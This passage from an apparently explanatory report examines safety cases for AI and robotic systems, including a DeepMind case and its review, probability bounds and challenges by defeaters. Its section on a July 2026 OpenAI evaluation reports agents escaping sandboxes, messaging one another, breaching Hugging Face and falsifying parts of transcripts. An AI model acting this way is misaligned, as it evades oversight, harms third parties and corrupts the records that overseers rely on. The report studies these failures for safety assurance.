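The first premise relies partly on another claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The argument is that if they can't, an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The external reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.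 Neither event involved stealth. In both cases, someone made a change through a privileged route, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so only the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe by the reviewers' definition. One example is enough to refute a general claim about people under oversight. DeepMind could answer that its controls are stricter than CrowdStrike's were, but it would then need evidence about those controls.

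The reviewers also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They had limited contact with DeepMind, so some of the documents they asked for may exist but not be public.

### Changes to the model and its tools

DeepMind's test results apply to the version it tested. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, however, the company assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach that capability either. The external reviewers point out that some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness also make an AI product more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to increase the same abilities that its safety case depends on being low. The reviewers recommend adding an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

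The software around a model can matter as much as the model's version. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports results from a test OpenAI built to measure how likely a model is to compromise computer infrastructure while it works on cybersecurity tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce that likelihood by a factor of more than 100.

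The post gives this ratio without the underlying rates. In a hypothetical case, a model that compromised infrastructure in one run in 10,000 with the product's software might do so in more than one run in 100 without it. Testing the product would then support a claim about the product but badly understate the risk of using the same model in a laboratory without those protections. The ratio comes from OpenAI's own test on one kind of task, so it would be wrong to apply it to other models or hazards.

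### The isolation failure of July 2026

OpenAI built that test after it failed to keep AI agents isolated in July 2026. It was evaluating the hacking abilities of several models, mainly an internal research model that it did not intend to release. It intended the agents to work in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without general internet access or contact with one another. But the agents communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

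The evaluation ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products because it was meant to find out what the models could do. Safeguards can hide a model's full ability, but without them testers have to rely on isolation to protect everyone outside the test. The supplier of the restart agent would face the same conflict if it switched off the agent's command filter to see what the agent might attempt.

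OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, so the assumption of isolation had some support, but there were early signs that it was false. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. On 19 July, a security alert prompted an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the agents' activity to a breach that Hugging Face had already made public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. As with Ariane 5, people in the organisation had information that contradicted an assumption, but those who relied on the assumption did not have that information.

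OpenAI responded by strengthening isolation, with network controls intended to hold even if one component fails. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which models use tools. It also set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI no longer assumes in its design of the network controls that every component will hold, but it still needs evidence that the controls work, which it intends to collect through continuous testing.

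An independent investigation confirmed that the agents had not been isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

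Contact between agents also changes what a test measures. Testers who launch a thousand runs usually treat them as separate attempts, but if the agents share discoveries, the results reflect what a group can achieve. According to OpenAI, agents that pool their work can become much more capable than any single agent. A safety argument based on what one agent can do alone would then understate what several can do together.

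METR's findings cast doubt on another assumption, that a transcript accurately records what an agent did. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the changes they found were small, but every conclusion testers draw from a transcript depends on its accuracy.

According to METR, some of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. Someone who assumed that every task had a legitimate solution would attribute a failure to a lack of ability, when the model might have had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI is now expanding its training so that models report broken tasks or stop safely.

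METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier episodes during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their work is good evidence that the isolation failed, but it is not evidence that the new controls are sufficient.

### A certificate with a limit of 8/255

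A threat model limits what an attacker can do, and some safety claims turn that limit into an exact number. Suppose the warehouse robot uses a neural network to decide whether a camera image contains a person. The image has 224 × 224 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network gives the same answer for an image x and for every image x′ that satisfies

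|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i

where brightness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker may change all 50,176 pixels at once, but none of them by more than 8 of the original 255 steps.

Suppose one of the robot's wheels rolls onto a mat and the camera tilts by one degree. The image rotates around its centre, and a point 100 pixels from the centre moves by 100 × π/180 ≈ 1.7 pixels. At the edge of a worker's bright jacket, a pixel that showed the floor may now show the jacket, and its brightness may rise from 40 to 200. This change of 160 steps is 20 times the limit. A single pixel like this puts the rotated image outside the set the proof covers.

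The network may still recognise the worker in the rotated image, but the certificate does not support that claim. The proof is correct for the changes it covers, which do not include every change that occurs in the warehouse. In this case, the rotation occurred without an attacker.

A sticker on the jacket can also exceed the limit. One that covers 20 × 20 pixels affects less than 1% of the image, but it may change each of those pixels by far more than 8 steps. The certificate does, however, cover a slight brightening of the whole image. The limit restricts how much each pixel changes, which is a poor guide to how likely a change is in a warehouse or how easily somebody could make it.

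The engineers could compute another certificate for rotations, for example up to five degrees in either direction. It would cover the tilted camera but not the sticker. It also would not cover an image that is both rotated and brighter, unless the proof allowed both changes together. The robot's separate margins for reaction time and braking have the same limitation.

Each certificate also applies to only one original image. If engineers compute certificates for 900 of 1,000 test images, they have a guarantee for those 900 and small changes to them. Each new picture from the camera needs its own calculation. Without it, the engineers have to assume that new pictures resemble the test images closely enough for the success rate to hold. This is the assumption of no distribution shift from the survey by Li and colleagues.

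Nobody has an exact description of everything an attacker could write to a language model, so developers often test a defence against a collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. A good result against a fixed collection of attacks is therefore evidence that the defence stops those attacks, but little evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it first.

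### The model and the system around it

The tools a test should cover depend on whether the safety claim is about a model or a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between the terms "AI model" and "AI system". They propose defining a model as its architecture and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

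By this definition, the restart agent is a system that includes a model, its instructions, its access to the robots' positions and a filter that blocks forbidden commands. If the supplier draws the boundary around the model alone, a dangerous restart order counts against the safety claim even if the filter would have blocked it. If the boundary includes the filter, the order may be harmless, but the supplier then needs evidence that the filter works and that nobody will switch it off.

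Two legal disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss show why a safety analysis should consider both the model and the application built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. It allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may have remained in the model. A model can therefore cause problems in one application but not in another, and changing the application can leave a problem in the model.

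*AI Safety* (2026) treats the boundary of the system under assurance as relative. That system may be a model alone, or an agent with its own tools and guardrails. When engineers add separate monitors and supervisory models, the whole combination can become the system under assurance at the next level. This is a sensible way to build up an argument, but "the AI system is safe" can then mean several different things. Each level also adds components that need their own evidence.

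The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered human misuse combined with scheming, or harm from honest mistakes. They had to define some of these terms themselves before they could judge the argument.

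A safety claim can state the limits within which it holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is safe when its inputs are text from internal data sources and its users are authorised employees. A narrower claim like this is easier to support, but someone has to keep the system within those limits. If an employee can paste in an email from outside the company, the system may receive inputs that the argument does not cover. Another kind of claim is that the system detects when it has left its tested limits and then stops, reduces its activity or hands over to a person. That claim needs evidence that the system can detect the change.

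### Recording what is inside, outside and excluded

Barrett and colleagues propose that every case include a description of the system in its context. The description would separate the parts the case assures from their environment, list what the case excludes, and state which changes to the system are allowed while the claim applies. They tried this on RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product code.

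| Part of the description | RobotCorp's case |
|---|---|
| Inside | The model with RobotCorp's own surrounding software and permissions, checks on the code it produces, and changes to the robots that limit the damage from harmful code |
| Environment | The base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, and laws and regulators |
| Excluded | Risks from code that people write, which an earlier safety case covers |
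| Permitted change | Updates during a three-month period, but a new model version needs fresh validation before the agent may add code to the product again |

The case relies on everything in the environment row but does not provide assurance for it. The row is therefore a list of assumptions, and a reader can ask who supports each one.

The boundary changed during the work. RobotCorp first wanted to use the agent throughout the company, but the team concluded that it could not make a safety case for that. It limited the agent to product development and widened the analysed system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings, which let it add controls there. It also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical one, whether to invest in more controls and evidence. In one of their prompts for reviewers, Barrett and colleagues ask whether a case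 holds only because somebody narrowed the boundary, the opposite of widening it as the team did here.

Because RobotCorp is fictional, the team had no evidence that the new controls would work. Some serious doubts also remained, including whether an AI agent could act faster than people could respond. The trial shows that a small team can produce such a description and that it prompts useful changes, but it does not show that the resulting system would be safe.

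The trial also tested whether RobotCorp could reuse DeepMind's case, and two mismatches were obstacles. DeepMind's argument assumed oversight inside Google, which a customer does not receive with the model. The thresholds for harm also differed. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from code failures below $10 million, while the external reviewers had taken "severe" to mean more than $1 billion. Even a perfect argument against losses above $1 billion would not cover losses between $10 million and $1 billion.

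Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component. It would state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do, so it would in effect be a contract for the model. Suppliers of safety-related components for cars and railways already provide such conditions. An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), focused on developers of the most capable models and excluded downstream companies that build products on them. A downstream company like RobotCorp has to write its own argument, and it can do this properly only if the developer tells it what the model's safety depends on.

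### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, question whether the safety cases that AI researchers propose should be called safety cases. They observe that these researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That record supports the proposals only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it.

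Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety arguments for AI often cover too little of a system's life. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. In much of the AI literature, a safety case instead uses tests to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests confirm some of those decisions, but nobody would accept an engine just because it had not failed under test.

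The researchers also object that AI safety cases concentrate on catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. A model with the wrong goals can also do less dramatic harm, for example by flattering users in ways that reinforce their biases. They also criticise one published case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument in between. In that argument, an author would have to explain why a test result applies to the deployed system, so leaving it out also hides the assumptions about ability, behaviour and tools.

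The July incident supports the objection about time. The harm occurred during an evaluation of a model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a safety case that started at deployment would have missed it. Companies' own statements of scope can also leave it unclear whether testing is covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for severe risks to externally deployed models. It covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. It could cover a research model under test only if running an evaluation counts as internal deployment.

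The critique is less fair to some of the work it discusses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly covers the later stages of a system's life. A developer could also reply that training a model differs from designing an engine. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade affects an engine's strength. But nobody can yet calculate how removing certain documents from the training data will affect everything a model does, so the developer has to train the model and test it.

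The example argument by Feakins and colleagues illustrates this difficulty. It divides the controls on each hazard into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards. One item of evidence for the development stage is that filtering the training data reduced harmful outputs by "X%" compared with earlier models. "X" is a placeholder that a developer could fill in only by testing the models. An argument that covers a system's whole life can address hazards that arise before release, but the developer would still have to show that this test drew out the model's full ability and that the result holds in use.

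## What doubt about an assumption does to a probability of harm

Most assumptions in a safety case are open to some doubt. For example, developers can rarely be certain that a test drew out a model's full ability. Engineers usually calculate the probability of harm as if every assumption were true, so doubt about any assumption is also doubt about that probability.

### Splitting a risk by whether an assumption is true

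Let H mean that harm occurs and A that an assumption is true. Harm can occur while A is true or while A is false, and the two probabilities add up to the total:

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A)

If P(H|A) stands for the probability of harm given that A is true, then P(H and A) equals P(H|A) multiplied by P(A). The same step for the second term gives

P(H) = P(H|A) P(A) + P(H|not A) P(not A)

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this formula to scientific reports on possible catastrophes, where A means that a report's whole argument is sound. They point out that a report's estimate of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is only P(H|A), because no argument can fully account for its own possible flaws.

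Suppose the warehouse robot's safety case puts the chance of a collision at one in a billion (10⁻⁹) each time the robot meets a person. The figure assumes that the fleet software never orders a stopped robot to move while somebody is in its path. There is a one in 1,000 chance that this assumption is false, and if it is, the chance of a collision at each meeting is one in 100. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

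This is ten thousand times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Halving the doubt about the fleet software would halve the total. Better brakes that cut the first figure to 10⁻¹² would leave the total practically unchanged. The correction matters mainly when the stated risk is very low. With the same doubt, a stated risk of 10% would change only to 9.99%.

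The figure of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two very different situations, so it would be wrong to treat a million meetings as a million independent chances of one in 100,000. That would suggest about ten collisions and almost no hope of avoiding them all. With n equal to one million, the probability of no collision is actually

0.999 × (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻²)ⁿ ≈ 0.998

The robots will probably hit nobody, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they will keep hitting people until somebody stops them. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses a similar split for software, where the uncertainty is whether the program contains any faults.

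### How likely an argument is to be flawed

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often serious arguments fail. One study of a biomedical database found that journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. The study used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions are a crude guide to safety cases, which have different authors and reviewers. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws may be higher.

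The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, began operating, physicists considered whether it could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, but Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in it. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the stated risk.

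The safety argument for that accelerator turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone who considers this evidence must live on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the argument's reassuring conclusion held up despite the flaw. P(H|not A) can therefore be very small, but analysts have to justify that claim.

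Ord and colleagues list three ways an argument can fail: its theory may be inadequate, its model may be inadequate, or its calculation may be wrong. Drawing the boundary of an analysis too narrowly is a failure of the model. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

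Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. Although the doubt never reaches zero, a system can still pass. According to Ord and colleagues, the remaining doubt is acceptable if P(H|not A) P(not A) is small compared with what is at stake. The formula doesn't determine what to do when nobody knows P(H|not A), which they consider the hardest quantity to estimate.

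### A bound that assumes the worst

A cautious engineer can avoid estimating P(H|not A) by setting it to 1. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who claims, without being certain, that a system's probability of failing on a demand is at most y. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Let x be the expert's doubt, the probability that the claim is false.

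With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the failure probability is then at most y. With probability x the claim is false, and in the worst case the system then fails every time. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is therefore at most

(1 − x) y + x = x + y − xy

An expert who is 95% confident in a failure probability of one in 10,000 can support a figure of only about 5%, since the doubt far outweighs the claim. To support one in 1,000 through the same claim, x + y − xy must be no more than 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴. This gives

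x ≤ (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) ÷ (1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0009

so the expert needs about 99.91% confidence. A stronger claim hardly helps. Even an expert who claims that the system never fails needs 99.9% confidence to support one in 1,000.

The bound is very pessimistic, because few systems that have passed any tests would fail on every demand. In a slide presentation, Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, gives a version that replaces the 1 with an upper limit on the failure probability if the claim is wrong. If that limit is one in 100, the confidence needed falls sharply:

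| Claimed failure probability | Confidence needed for 10⁻³ if the system might always fail | Confidence needed if it fails at most once in 100 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.95% | 94.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.91% | 90.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.90% | 90.1% |
| 0 | 99.90% | 90.0% |

The limit may also be wrong. Suppose the expert is 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than one in 10,000. To support an overall failure probability of one in 1,000, they must also be about 99.96% confident that it is no higher than one in 100. The expert still needs high confidence, but the one in 100 claim is 100 times weaker than the one in 10,000 claim, and a simple backup device and a moderate number of tests might support it.

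### Lines of evidence that share an assumption

Engineers often try to reduce doubt with a second line of evidence. Suppose the robot's developers have a track test and a computer simulation, and each leaves 5% doubt that the robot will stop in time. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 20 times smaller than the doubt left by either one alone.

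Now suppose both rely on the supplier's figure for how far away the sensor detects people, and that this shared assumption accounts for 1 percentage point of each 5% doubt. If the figure is wrong, both lines fail together. The remaining 4 points can still fail independently, so the joint doubt is about

0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116

or 1.2%, nearly five times as much as before. A third line with the same weakness would bring it down only to about 1.0%, because no number of lines that share the assumption can remove the 1% doubt about it. A direct measurement of the detection distance would help more than another simulation.

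Often, nobody knows how much two lines share. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give bounds for this situation as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging assurance cases. The lines might overlap completely, in which case the second adds nothing, so the safe choice is to use the confidence that the better line gives alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat doubtful independence more harshly than this. In one example, tests leave 5% doubt that a program is free of code that can never run, and an automatic analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two lines of evidence are independent, together they leave 0.5% doubt, which gives 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence in independence and get 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from the tests alone, so adding evidence appears to lower confidence.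 If only independence is in doubt, the split formula gives a more sensible result. Even if the two lines overlap completely, the tests still give 95% confidence, so the overall confidence is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Repeated tests can share an assumption too. If everybody stands still in a million simulated runs, none of them tests what happens when people move. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that engineers who wrongly treat software runs as independent can make dangerously optimistic claims. The effect of this mistake ranges from almost nothing to too large to ignore. In some cases, a system with no failures deserves less confidence than one with a few, perhaps because an unbroken record may mean the runs were all alike. Independence is easier to defend if demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively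 reset between them, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

Doubts accumulate when an argument depends on every one of its steps. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim holds only if monitoring detects a new kind of cyber attack, staff revise the safety case in time, and somebody takes the system offline. Earlier researchers put confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so confidence in the whole claim is the product of the three figures, about 22%.

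### Which assumption to check first

Sensitivity analysis shows which doubts matter most. An analyst changes the confidence in one part of a safety case, recalculates the result, and repeats this for the other parts. With the split formula, the contribution of an assumption is roughly the chance that it is false multiplied by the risk if it is. The following figures for the robot are invented:

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Collision risk per meeting if false | Contribution |
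|---|---|---|---|
| Dust does not delay detection | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| The brakes reach 2 m/s² | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| The fleet software never restarts a robot with a person in its path | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

The assumption about dust is the most doubtful, but removing this doubt would reduce the total probability of harm by less than 1%, because the robot's spare distance covers most delays. Halving the doubt about the fleet software would reduce the total by about 45%. The developers should therefore check the assumption about the fleet software first, even though it is the one they trust most.

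A similar calculation works for confidence in a claim. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of an algorithm with test results and a formal proof. They are 90% confident in the test results but judge that the tests alone give only 17% support to the claim that the algorithm is correct. The proof would settle the matter, but nobody has reviewed it, so they are only 50% confident in it. If either can support the claim and nothing else does, the total confidence is

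1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 58%

Certainty about the test results would raise the total by less than 1 percentage point, but a review that raised confidence in the proof to 90% would bring it to about 92%.

Most safety cases are structured as trees, which can hide doubts that affect several branches. On one project, engineers discovered after issuing a safety case that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This put every result from that equipment in doubt, but the tree had no links between those results. Hobbs and colleagues therefore record with each item of evidence who produced and approved it, what equipment they used and the dates.

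Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an invented 105-node safety case for a train control system. Their program detected that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report within three hours. When it reduced confidence in all her approvals, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%, because she had approved almost all the verification reports. The example shows that the method can find when a top claim depends heavily on one reviewer, but nobody had yet tried it on a real safety case. They also admit that a careless reviewer could defeat the check by waiting a few days before approving a report unread.

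Sensitivity analysis can also show that an assumption needs evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby modelled the testing of a program with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain conditions with probabilities for how each depends on others. Their argument assumed that the test oracle, which decides whether each result is right, was correct. In the model, an incorrect program passed its tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle was poor. Requiring the specification to be clearly testable, which should make the oracle more reliable, reduced this to 13%. They "plucked from the air" the probabilities they used, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

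### The dispute over measuring confidence

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, doubted that such calculations give trustworthy results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined 12 techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results remained plausible. Nine techniques gave implausible results. The other three did not pass the test either, because the researchers had no worked example to reproduce for two of them and the example for the third was unsuitable.

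In six techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide bad or missing evidence for another. In one example, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence on whether one of them had been removed was strongly unfavourable, yet the calculated support for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. An assessor who looked only at the overall figure might never investigate the problem.

The results of three techniques changed greatly when an analyst divided the hazards differently. In the same example, Graydon and Holloway combined 19 of the hazards into one, and the support dropped from 0.77 to 0.08, even though the system and what the evidence showed about it had not changed.

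Another technique gave nearly the same result even when an assumption was in serious doubt. In its example, the argument was that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated the hazards on a list. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Anyone who relied on this result would conclude that it hardly mattered if the list was almost certainly incomplete.

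Only two of the 12 techniques came with empirical evidence. One was an experiment with 31 students, whose answers the researchers used both to set the technique's parameters and to assess it. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, which is evidence of their opinions but not of its accuracy. Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that analysts have to enter. They propose three tests for future research:

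- People who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results.
- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents.

The third test is difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond that many of the implausible results come from calculating confidence in arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters and check the logic, and they calculate confidence only if they accept the argument and any residual doubts. They would therefore reject the case whose list is almost certainly incomplete. When the doubt is milder, they multiply their confidence in the rest of the argument by their confidence that the list is complete. If they have 90%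 confidence in the rest of the argument, the result is 89.9% when they are 99.9% confident in the list and 76.5% when they are 85% confident in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on how analysts divide a claim. One of their formulas averages the confidence in separate parts, so parts at 95% and 50% give 72.5%. If an analyst splits the first part into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because smaller parts would normally have weaker evidence. Their weighted formula is a better safeguard, because the ten new parts together keep the original part's weight and the result stays at 72.5%, but somebody still has to choose the weights. They also answer the critique with calculations, which do not show that assessors would agree on the inputs or that high confidence predicts safe operation.

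Avoiding numbers also has risks, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention two examples. In the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns they had not put into numbers.

Analysts can use the formulas more modestly, to decide where to focus effort. Hobbs and colleagues treat the initial confidence levels as starting points and compare ratios instead of absolute values. Bloomfield similarly describes the purpose as exploring trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". This use depends less on accurate inputs, because a ranking can stay the same when the individual figures are wrong. In the robot's table, the fleet software contributes ten times as much as the brakes, so it stays first even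 if its contribution is five times too high. If the chance that its assumption is false were one in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, the brakes would come first. An analyst should therefore vary the inputs over their plausible range before using the ranking.

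## Finding gaps by challenging the argument

An analyst can rank only the assumptions that somebody has listed, so the ranking of doubts about the warehouse robot leaves out the assumption that people stand still. One way to find unlisted assumptions is to attack the safety case by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the case may fail.

A defeater can target a claim, an item of evidence, or an inference, which is the step that leads from the evidence to the claim. The robot's case could face one of each:

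- Against the claim: a robot of the same model hit somebody in another warehouse. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the claim is false.
- Against the evidence: the testers used new tyres, but the robots in the warehouse have worn ones. The claim may still be true, but the test report gives it less support.
- Against the inference: the calculation starts at the sensor, and nobody has checked whether a load can stick out in front of it. This is an undercutting defeater.

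Hawkins (2025) explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that an undercutting defeater casts doubt on whether the argument supports the conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is untrue. This kind of defeater is the most likely to expose an unstated assumption, because such an assumption is usually a missing part of an inference. Here the unstated assumption is that nothing on the robot extends beyond its sensor.

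Eliminative argumentation builds a case by searching for defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein described it in a 2015 report for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. People raise defeaters against each part of the case, and confidence in the claim grows as they answer them. More brake tests on a dry floor would add little confidence, because they would not answer any defeater about wet floors, people on foot or the fleet software.

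*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the search for defeaters works in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. Assurance case writers try to write each step so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Where the sub-claims are not enough, they add a "side-claim" that states what else must be true. The robot's comparison of distances would need the side-claim that the person does not move between detection and stopping. Once this assumption is written down, a reviewer can challenge it directly.

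### Challenging the robot's case part by part

A reviewer can go through the elements of the robot's diagram and ask of each one how it might fail.

| Element | Question | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: the robot stops before it reaches a person | Has a robot like this ever hit anyone? | An earlier robot with the same sensor hit a kneeling worker | Show that the sensor now detects kneeling people at 2 m |
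| Strategy: compare the stopping distance with the detection distance | If both distances are right, how could the robot still hit somebody? | The person walks towards the robot | Lower the speed and include the person's movement |
| Solution: report of brake tests | Does the test match the robot in use? | The test robot carried no load | Repeat the test with a full load |
| Context: the robot's own sensor, controller and brakes | What else can make the robot move? | The fleet software sends a command | Extend the analysis to the fleet software |
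| Assumption: the floor is dry | When would this be false? | A cleaning machine wets the aisle | Keep robots out until the floor is dry |
| Justification: the robot cannot steer around a person | Is stopping always safe? | The load slides off under hard braking | Analyse how workers secure the load |

The question about the strategy exposes the problem of the walking person because the reviewer has to imagine a collision while accepting everything in the case, including that the robot detects somebody at 2 m and stops within 1.6 m.

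A reviewer can imagine that collision more easily by listing everything that might change between the two moments the safety case compares, when the sensor detects the person and when the robot stops. The list might include the floor, the robot's commands and the person's position. The safety case assumes that the person stays still, but nothing in the warehouse ensures this.

Hawkins gives five ways to respond to a challenge. The argument's author can show that the challenge is wrong, change the system or the argument, add an argument for trusting a doubtful document, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for the problem while the system is in use. The challenge about a person walking towards the robot requires a change to the system or the argument. The developers could limit the robot to about 1.15 m/s, since at that speed it can stop in time for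 somebody who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s.

An answer can have defeaters of its own. Suppose somebody runs towards the slower robot at 3 m/s. The robot takes about 0.9 s to stop, and the runner covers about 2.6 m in that time, which is more than the detection distance. The robot would have to drive at about 0.56 m/s or slower to stop in time for a runner. The warehouse might find this too slow and limit the claim to people who walk. The case should then list running as an unanswered defeater, so that whoever approves the robot knows about it.

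### A separate argument for each link

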